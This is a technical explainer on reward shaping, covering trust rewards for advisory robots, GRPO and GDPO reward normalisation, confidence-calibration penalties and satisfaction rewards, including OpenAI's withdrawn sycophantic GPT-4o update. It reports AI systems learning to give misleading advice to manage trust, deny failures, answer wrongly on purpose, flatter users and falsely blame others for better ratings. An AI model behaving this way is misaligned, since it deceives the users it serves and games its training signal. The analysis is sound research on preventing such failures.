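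The added term is potential-based, with a potential Φ that depends on trust. Its discounted sum telescopes, so the expected auxiliary return of a policy π is $\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \Phi(s_1)$, where $s_{N+1}$ is the state after the last round. The designer doesn't reset the final potential to zero, so the term can change which policy is best.

By the general ceiling on lost task performance, the loss is at most the extra auxiliary return that the trained policy π′ earns compared with the task-optimal policy π*. Both policies start from the same state, so $\Phi(s_1)$ cancels:

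$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi') \le \gamma^N\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\big)$$

To keep the loss within a budget ε, it is enough that the difference in expected final potential does not exceed $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$.

### From a loss budget to a reward

The designer doesn't know in advance which final parameters either policy will produce, so Guo and colleagues make the condition cover all the possible ones. If the robot gives K correct recommendations in N rounds, the final parameters are $\alpha_1 + w^s K$ and $\beta_1 + w^f(N-K)$, whatever the order of successes and failures. These possible values all lie on one line, and the potential must vary by no more than $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon$ along it.

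They choose a linear potential, Φ = aα + bβ. One more success and one fewer failure changes its final value by $aw^s - bw^f$, and there are N such steps from one end of the line to the other. Guo and colleagues want the largest possible difference in reward between a right and a wrong recommendation, which leads to a linear program:

$$\max_{a,b}\; aw^s - bw^f \quad\text{subject to}\quad -\frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N} \le aw^s - bw^f \le \frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N}$$

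Many pairs of a and b reach the upper limit. Guo and colleagues pick the one with b = 0, which gives

$$\Phi(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N w^s}\,\alpha$$

The result simplifies further, though the paper doesn't take this step. Putting the potential and the final value of α into the telescoped total gives

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N}K \;-\; \big(\gamma^{-N}-1\big)\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha_1}{N w^s}$$

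The second part depends only on the starting state, so it adds the same constant for every policy. Apart from that constant, the scheme adds exactly ε/N to the training return for each expected correct recommendation. Since K lies between 0 and N, the total bonuses of two policies can differ by at most ε, so the loss is at most ε.

Setting b = 0 makes no difference either. The final potential varies with K only through $aw^s - bw^f$, so every solution of the linear program adds ε/N per correct recommendation. The trust model still affects the robot's behaviour, but only by predicting how the person will respond.

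With N = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 30 and $w^s$ = 1, the coefficient of α is about 8.6 and each correct recommendation adds 3. If the trained robot makes eight correct recommendations on average and the task-optimal robot makes six, the loss is at most 2 × 3 = 6, well below the limit of 30.

The value of 3 is discounted to the start of the mission. A designer could get the same effect without a potential by giving a bonus for each correct recommendation and raising it from 3 in the first round to about 7.7 in the tenth. The hand-chosen bonus from 2021 instead shrank during the mission.

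### The search-and-rescue simulation

Guo and colleagues tested the method on the protective-gear mission with γ = 0.9, assuming that distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. They computed the robot's best first recommendation for a range of starting values of α and β. The robot estimated the danger at the first site as 0.06, so honest advice was to go without gear.

With ε = 0, there was no trust reward, and the robot's advice switched from honest to misleading when trust fell below about one half. With ε = 30, the robot gave honest advice from a larger range of starting points, and with ε = 300 it did so from most starting points. The loss in task return stayed within ε.

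In a mission with only one site and a danger of 0.06, going without gear has an expected cost of 12.2 and wearing it has an expected cost of 50.7. If the person's trust is 0.3, honest advice leads to an expected cost of 39.1 and misleading advice to 23.8, so honesty raises the expected cost by about 15.4. Honest advice is right 94% of the time and misleading advice 6% of the time, so honesty adds 0.88ε to the expected trust reward. The robot therefore becomes honest once ε exceeds about 17.5.

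Honest advice would fit within a budget of 16 in this example, but the scheme wouldn't produce it. With a budget of 100, the loss would still be 15.4. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient for a small loss but not necessary, so it can rule out potentials that would have been safe.

A budget of 300 is also too large to constrain the robot much in this mission. If all danger levels are equally likely, the better choice about gear saves an average of 23 per site over the worse one. Discounted at γ = 0.9, the total difference is only about 233, even over an endless series of sites. A robot could therefore lead the person to the wrong choice at every site and, on average, still be within the budget.

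Guo and colleagues noticed that as ε increased, the total training value became highest for people who started with low trust. They suggest that the trust reward dominated the total and that the robot could earn more of it from low-trust states. Another possible reason is the constant in the simplified formula. For N = 10, $w^s$ = 1 and ε = 300, it subtracts about 56 for each unit of $\alpha_1$, so the total for a person who starts with α = 20 begins about 1,065 lower than for one who starts with α = 1. Ten correct recommendations can add only 300. The robot cannot choose how much a person trusts it at the start, so this difference gives it no reason to make people distrust it.

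### What the guarantee assumes about people

The 2023 study had no human participants, and its robot knew in advance how the person would respond. Real people's responses vary more. In the 2020 paper, the Beta model predicted most participants' trust accurately but was far off for some. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues sorted participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout.

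The ceiling on the loss holds even if the trust model is inaccurate, because the added term amounts to a count of correct recommendations, but the robot must be optimal for the person it is actually working with. If it plans for the wrong kind of person, it falls short of the best training return, and the ceiling rises by that shortfall. In the 2021 simulation with low initial trust, wrongly assuming reverse psychology lowered the mission reward by 98, from −711 to −809. That drop is larger than the difference between a trust budget of 20 and one of 30.

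The guarantee also limits only how much task return the robot loses. A robot could give up task return to offer more accurate advice and still gain no trust from a disbeliever.

Another problem is that the best advice may turn out to be unnecessary most of the time. Suppose injuries count ten times as much as in the simulation. Wearing gear is then the better choice whenever the danger exceeds about 4.5%. At a danger of 10%, the robot should recommend gear, but nine times out of ten there will be no threat, so the recommendation will count as a failure and trust will fall. A large enough trust reward would push the robot towards telling people to go without gear.

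*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found in simulation that trust was generally low when a very cautious robot advised an equally cautious person. The robot planned for the average outcome, but the person judged it by what actually happened, so its caution often looked excessive to them.

### More trust or better-founded trust

In the model of Guo and colleagues, a robot can earn trust only by being right, but real robots have other ways to earn it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports an experiment in which a long explanation was best for repairing low trust, but denial was best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly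 restored their belief in the robot's reliability. A robot rewarded for measured trust could therefore learn to deny its failures. A loss budget wouldn't prevent this, because a denial may not reduce task return.

Guo and colleagues also describe a variant that calibrates trust to a target t*. The robot earns a reward when expected trust moves closer to the target and a penalty when it moves away. They did not simulate this variant, and their linear potential cannot produce it, because it rewards every correct recommendation equally, however high trust already is. One potential that could work is

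$$\Phi(\alpha,\beta) = -c\,\left|\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} - t^*\right|$$

For a target of 0.7, the distance from the target can vary by at most 0.7, so setting c to $\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon/0.7$ keeps the loss within ε. With ε = 30, ending the mission 0.1 away from the target then lowers the robot's training return by about 4.3.

However, a robot rewarded for calibration gains from giving bad advice when its partner trusts it too much, because trust in this model falls only when the robot is wrong. The robot in the table-clearing simulation similarly failed on purpose. A robot could instead honestly tell people how often it makes mistakes, but the designer would have to include that action in the model.

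The designer also has to choose a target level of trust, and the right level changes with the robot's reliability at each task. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) avoids a fixed target by measuring miscalibration as the reward a team loses by following wrong opinions. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that the trust a team needs varies with context, and proposes that robots estimate trust as they work and adapt to it.

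### Studies with people

Recent experiments have tested related methods on people, though not the 2023 trust reward. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) kept trust out of the reward, as Chen and colleagues had. Its robot collected objects and could ask a human supervisor for help. A policy that accounted for trust outperformed the best policy that ignored it, and the estimates suggested that asking for help with difficult objects can increase trust.

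In 2024, Bhat and colleagues tried to gain trust by having an advising system adopt each person's priorities. Twenty-four students completed three missions of 40 sites each, choosing at every site between saving time and using an armoured robot for protection. One version of the system kept fixed weights for health and time. Another learned the participant's weights but used them only to predict behaviour, and a third adopted them as its own.

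| Advising system | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations accepted (of 40) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned weights, for prediction only | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Adopted the participant's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and acceptance were significant, but the difference in performance was not. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide well without the advice. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on performance in either direction.

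In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If the car is predictable, drivers learn that it will give way, so they stop letting it in. If it is unpredictable, they yield more often but trust it less. The controller weighs influence against trust, and a separate limit on task cost excludes any planned route with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

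Thirty people drove a simulated car through 20 merges with each of three versions of the robot and rated each version on a seven-point scale. Median trust was 5 for the trust-only version, 2 for the influence-only version and 3 for a version that switched between the two modes. Median comfort was 5, 2 and 4 respectively. The switching version got drivers to yield about as well as the influence-only version did, and its trust ratings were significantly higher.

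All three versions planned under the same limit on task cost. But in tests with simulated drivers, the human car made about 28% more progress against the trust-only version than against the influence-only one, meaning the robot got it to yield less often. One likely reason is that the limit applies to plans only five steps long, while drivers learn to exploit the robot over many encounters.

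## What happens when language models are trained on several rewards at once?

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, brevity and the right format. The results about added terms carry over because writing text is a decision process, usually with the reward given only at the end and no discounting. Each chosen token is simply appended to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model, as Yang and colleagues point out.

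### Potential-based terms in text generation

With γ = 1, the potential differences over a whole answer y to a prompt x add up to

$$\Phi(x,y) - \Phi(x)$$

If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(x), which is the same for all answers to that prompt. The term therefore can't change which answer is best, but it can move credit between tokens. Suppose the potential is a running estimate of the chance that the answer will be right, starting at 0.5, and a correct answer earns a task reward of 1.

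| Answer | Potential before each of three steps | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, −0.6, −0.2 | −0.5 |

The two totals differ by 1, as they would without the term, but the rewards now show that the second step of the wrong answer was the mistake.

Some training algorithms can't use this detail. If an algorithm scores only whole answers and compares answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels. If it credits each token with the rewards that come after it, the term subtracts the potential of the text so far, which doesn't depend on the next token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that rewards received before a token don't change that token's average update, only its noise. The same argument applies to the subtracted potential. A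 potential has more influence on algorithms that score a token using the next few rewards and a learned estimate of the rest.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove the invariance result for language-model agents. They study the harness, the program that surrounds a language model and decides when to look something up, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. As before, the final potential must be zero, and the result does not cover a flat bonus for an action. For example, a large enough bonus for checking can make the harness check when it should submit.

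Yi and Song then set all the potentials to zero and trained the harness on the task score alone, leaving the language model unchanged. Their experiments suggest that an agent can learn to check its work without a bonus for checking, but they therefore don't test shaping. Across six domains, the trained harness checked before submitting in 113 of 1,080 episodes, up from 1 before training. Its accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on coding, 18.2 on a retail task and 13.2 on a database task, and changed by between −1.3 and 2.6 points in five other settings. Forcing a check before every submission never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The coding gain is weaker evidence than the retail and database gains because the coding score itself gave credit for testing and checking.

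### A learned term without a fixed final potential

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) claims that adding a term learned by a neural network to the reward doesn't change the best policy. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network to score a whole answer, then adds 0.3 times this score to the score from a reward model. To get this policy invariance, Chu penalises the network when its score can't be written as a sum of potential differences over the tokens.

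This condition leaves out the final potential. The method doesn't require Φ(x,y) to be zero, and without that requirement any score can be written as a sum of potential differences, because the potential can stay at zero until the answer ends and then jump to the score. So in principle the penalty doesn't rule out any score, and its small value after training (0.0034) doesn't show that the best answers stayed the same. In the proof sketch, Chu correctly states that the sum depends only on the first and last states, then concludes that it doesn't depend on the policy. This doesn't follow in text generation, because the last state is the finished answer, which the policy generates.

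For example, if the reward model scores two answers 0.8 and 0.7 and the network scores them 0 and 1, the second answer gets the higher total, so the order reverses. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but the network would then add the same amount to every answer, so it could not score preferred answers above rejected ones, as Chu trains it to do.

MeRLa improved the results. With LLaMA-3-8B and three runs per method, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test judged by a language model, was 90.8%, compared with 84.3% for the same training without the network. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. The network probably acts as a second reward model and changes what the policy is trained to maximise. That change may be for the better, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee it.

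### How group normalisation changes a weight

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer gets a total reward $R_i$. GRPO turns these rewards into training signals by comparing them within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in answers with positive signals more likely and those in answers with negative signals less likely. Shen and colleagues explain that this comparison saves memory by replacing a separate network for estimating values.

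Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a small bonus can produce a large signal.

| Rewards of four answers | Training signals |
|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| All right, small bonuses: 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| All right, bonuses ten times larger: 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

When all the answers are right, a bonus of at most 0.03 produces signals as strong as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. Lowering its weight has no effect until the differences become tiny. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It is 0.0001 in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026). That paper also uses the sample standard deviation, which would give 1.16 and 0.39 instead of 1.34 and 0.45.)

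This can cost far more accuracy than the weight suggests. Suppose a model can write long answers that are always right, or short answers that are wrong with probability q. Every short answer earns a bonus of 0.01. Under the plain sum of rewards, short answers are better only if q is below 1%. With GRPO, a group of two long and two short answers gives these signals:

| Short answers that are right | Probability | Total signal for the two short answers |
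|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − q)² | 2 |
| One | 2q(1 − q) | −1.14 |
| Neither | q² | −2 |

On average, the signal favours short answers until q reaches about 37%. If q is 20%, the signal also favours them in groups with one or three short answers, so training would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for a bonus of 0.01. The earlier ceiling on lost task performance would be 1 point here, but it applies to training that maximises R + λF, which GRPO doesn't do because it divides by a different number in each group.

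Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't solve this problem, because the signals are nearly the same in all three rows. Leaving out the division solves it in principle, since the average signal is then proportional to 0.01 − q.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the rewards before normalising also discards information about how much each one contributed. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum get the same signal if the rest of the group is unchanged. For instance, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format might both total 1.

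Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give another example. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, GRPO gives signals of −0.71 and 0.71. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first. It then combines the results with the designer's weights:

$$A_i = w_1A_i^{(1)} + \dots + w_nA_i^{(n)}$$

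When one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, their signals become 1.41 and −1.41. A last step rescales the signals across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO applies the weights after normalising within groups, so they can again limit the effect of a bonus. With a length weight of 0.01 in the example above, GDPO favours short answers only if they are wrong less than about 0.9% of the time. If the designer instead puts the 0.01 inside the reward and sets the weight to 1, normalisation removes it, and GDPO favours short answers unless they are always wrong.

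Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. They used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the signals kept the scale of the rewards, but the model never learned the format. This may be because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

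*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a clearer case of one reward overwhelming another. The researchers combined a reward for agreement between answers, which ranges from 0 to 1, with a reward for the model's certainty, which has a different scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, the certainty reward dominated the updates by a factor of about ten, and accuracy fell.

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also normalises rewards separately, arguing that a format reward can reach its maximum early and then dominate the total. But when every answer in a group has the right format, GRPO already removes this reward by subtracting the mean. The format reward can dominate only in groups where some answers still have the wrong format.

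Rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence even when each is normalised separately. A reward gives no signal in a group where every answer earns the same amount of it. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised GDPO, a reward's total squared signal is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If format varies in 80% of groups and correctness in 10%, format has eight times the total squared signal. The paper proposes adjusting the weights to compensate.

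Correlated rewards cause another imbalance, because two rewards that measure almost the same thing act much like one reward with double the weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* and *CorrGRPO* (2026) both account for these correlations when combining the rewards.

### What rewards for length, format and language cost

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Each answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within the limit. The models learned to stay within the limit first, which was the easier objective. In the training run the paper describes in most detail, models trained with GRPO and GDPO both earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but under GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps.

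At equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both receive a reward of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore tried lowering the length weight for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. The share of overlong answers barely changed at weights of 0.75 and 0.5. It clearly rose on AIME, a set of competition problems, only when the weight was 0.25.

They had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. LASER and S-GRPO, two other methods for shortening a model's reasoning, also restrict it this way. The table shows the results on AIME with both weights set to 1.

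| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Restricting the reward let the model write longer answers when it needed them, and accuracy rose. With GDPO, the model was more accurate than before training and exceeded the limit far less often. These runs don't show how much the length reward lowered accuracy, because none of them trained on correctness alone. GDPO's advantage also varied. With the unrestricted reward, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on the other four benchmarks, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two.

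The theory shows what the restriction can and can't do. Suppose a long answer is right with probability $p_L$ and a short one with probability $p_S$, and the length reward has weight λ. If every short answer earns the reward, the short answer is better in training when $p_S + \lambda > p_L$. If only correct ones do, it is better when

$$(1+\lambda)\,p_S > p_L$$

With λ = 1 and a long answer that is right 80% of the time, the unrestricted reward favours a short answer that is never right. The restricted reward favours a short answer only if it is right more than 40% of the time. The restricted reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it can still favour a short answer that is more likely to be wrong than the long one. Limiting that risk requires a smaller λ and a training method that preserves that smaller weight.

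Adding a third reward had mixed results in programming. Liu and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for programs that run without errors, on top of the rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed barely changed (65.8% to 65.6%). On another benchmark, Taco, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%, which is possible because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

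DeepSeek made a similar trade-off when it trained its reasoning model R1 in 2025. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. When DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward, performance was slightly lower with it. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the text easier to read.

### Rewards for stated confidence

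A model rewarded only for correct answers has no reason to admit doubt. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs no more than declining to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. They subtracted the Brier penalty, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

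$$y - (q-y)^2$$

With full confidence (q = 1), a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. With no confidence (q = 0), both earn 0.

The penalty might seem to favour answers that are certain to be wrong, since it is easy to be accurate about those. A short calculation shows that it doesn't. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

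and its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state for any answer is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The penalty isn't potential-based, but it leaves the best answer unchanged. It also determines the best confidence to state, which the correctness reward alone doesn't do.

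If the penalty has weight λ, an answer with honest confidence earns

$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda p^2$$

The expected reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if λ is at most 1. At λ = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.4 + 0.32 = −0.08 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it gets the higher reward in training.

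*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the Brier-based reward in terms of a person who uses an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least t. That person gains 1 − t from using a right answer and loses t from using a wrong one. The reward is exactly twice the person's average result over all values of t from 0 to 1, so it suits a developer who doesn't know how cautious the model's users will be.

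The proof covers the choice of an answer once the reasoning is finished. Over the whole response, the penalty can still favour a less accurate way of reasoning if it makes the model's errors easier to predict. Suppose one method is right 60% of the time but gives no indication of when, and another is right 55% of the time and always reveals whether its answer is correct. With honest confidence, the first scores 0.6² = 0.36 and the second scores 0.55. The general ceiling limits this effect. The most accurate policy could state 50% confidence every time, for a penalty of 0.25, so a model that reaches its training optimum loses at most λ/4 in accuracy, or 25 percentage points at λ = 1.

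### Which confidence penalties are safe

The logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probability forecasts, adds ln(q) to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. As with the Brier penalty, the model does best on any given answer by stating its honest confidence. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 + ln(0.5) on average, or about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence. The model therefore does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its answer would have less than about a 65% chance of being right.

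Reducing the weight on the logarithm makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. At a weight of 0.1, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward only when the honest answer's chance of being correct is below about 0.012%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found a general test. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For honest confidence to be optimal, the two functions must satisfy

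$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

As the chance of being right increases, the expected reward for an honest answer then changes at the rate f − g. The likeliest answer is therefore best if f, the reward for a correct answer, is at least as large as g, the reward for a wrong one, at every level of confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, it is enough to check this as confidence approaches zero. For the Brier penalty with weight λ, f then approaches 1 − λ and g approaches 0, so the condition holds when λ ≤ 1. For the logarithmic penalty, f approaches minus infinity, so no positive weight satisfies the condition.

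A logarithm can pass if it applies only to wrong answers. One scheme that Tan and colleagues tested gives c, the stated confidence, for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so both rewards are zero when c is zero. This scheme penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas the Brier penalty lowers it by 0.04 in both cases. In their experiments, models' stated confidence tended to err in whichever direction the scheme penalised less.

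Tan and colleagues also found that models trained on reading and mathematics questions with unsafe schemes sometimes learned to answer selected questions wrongly with low confidence, while models trained with safe schemes did not. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues had earlier tried unsafe schemes too but found no concrete evidence of this behaviour.

### How well confidence training works

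Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns of the table are averages over six datasets the model wasn't trained on.

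| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, and accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. On the other datasets, the calibration error was less than half as large as with the correctness reward alone, but at 0.21 it was still large. Damani and colleagues note that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

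The results were similar in mathematics. The penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. A second model matched this calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but using it meant training and running another large model. When Damani and colleagues first gave the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, down from 50.9% without the examples. They suspect that the extra training made the model forget other skills.

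Part of the improvement came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On HotpotQA, this instruction lowered the calibration error of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 without the instruction and 0.03 with it, so the penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method, starting from the same reward and also using confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. The guarantee concerns expected reward, so it may not hold if a developer divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, as in standard GRPO. Damani and colleagues used a modified form of GRPO.

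## Do rewards for user satisfaction and comfort serve the user?

A confidence reward checks a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right. A reward for satisfaction or comfort has no such check, because it records the user's reaction, which an agent can improve without helping the user.

Suppose the user caused the fault by changing a setting, and the support assistant has fixed it and now has to explain what went wrong. Users rate the conversation 0.7 out of 1 on average if the assistant tells them the truth, and 0.9 if it blames the manufacturer. The task reward is 10 either way, so if the ratings are the auxiliary term, the false explanation earns more total reward in training at any positive weight. The performance loss is zero, which is within any loss budget, but a user who hears the false explanation will probably cause the same fault again.

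A small weight that only decides between policies with equal task reward looked harmless when the added term rewarded short answers. If the term rewards high user ratings, it can favour a harmful policy in a tie, because the task reward doesn't count the harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

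OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's published guidelines, and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

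Thresholds are one explanation of how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.4 points towards flattery. One or two of these changes would leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

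Outsiders can't check whether this is what happened. OpenAI's post omits the signals' weights, what the primary signal measured, how much more sycophantic the model became, and how many users tried it before release. So it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

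The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest, the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new signal had trained the model to draw much the same reactions from users, so a good A/B result was weak evidence that the model had improved.

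OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the unintended behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

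OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some updates on volunteers first, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Satisfaction rewards in recommender systems

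Satisfaction rewards have had better reported results in recommender systems, partly because the original reward was a poor guide to what users want. A system trained on clicks and viewing time learns to hold attention. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million items that users of a commercial platform had both consumed and rated in a survey. People who had finished the same fraction of an item often gave it very different ratings.

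Only about 2% of users answered the surveys, and about one interaction in thousands had a rating, so Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a network to predict the missing ratings. It estimates the probability p that a user would give an item 4 or 5 stars out of 5, using the user's history, the item, its creator and the time spent on it. Most survey responses were favourable, and a model trained on them without correction could predict that everyone likes everything. The researchers therefore gave unfavourable responses three to five times the weight in training and then recalibrated the predictions.

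The prediction multiplies the engagement reward instead of adding to it. With $r_e$ for engagement, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} p\,r_e & \text{if } p > 0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cut-off made a large difference. Suppose a user watches one video for 10 minutes with p = 0.95 and another for 14 minutes with p = 0.7. Plain multiplication scores them 9.5 and 9.8, so the less satisfying video ranks higher. With the cut-off, the second video scores zero. In the live experiment, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

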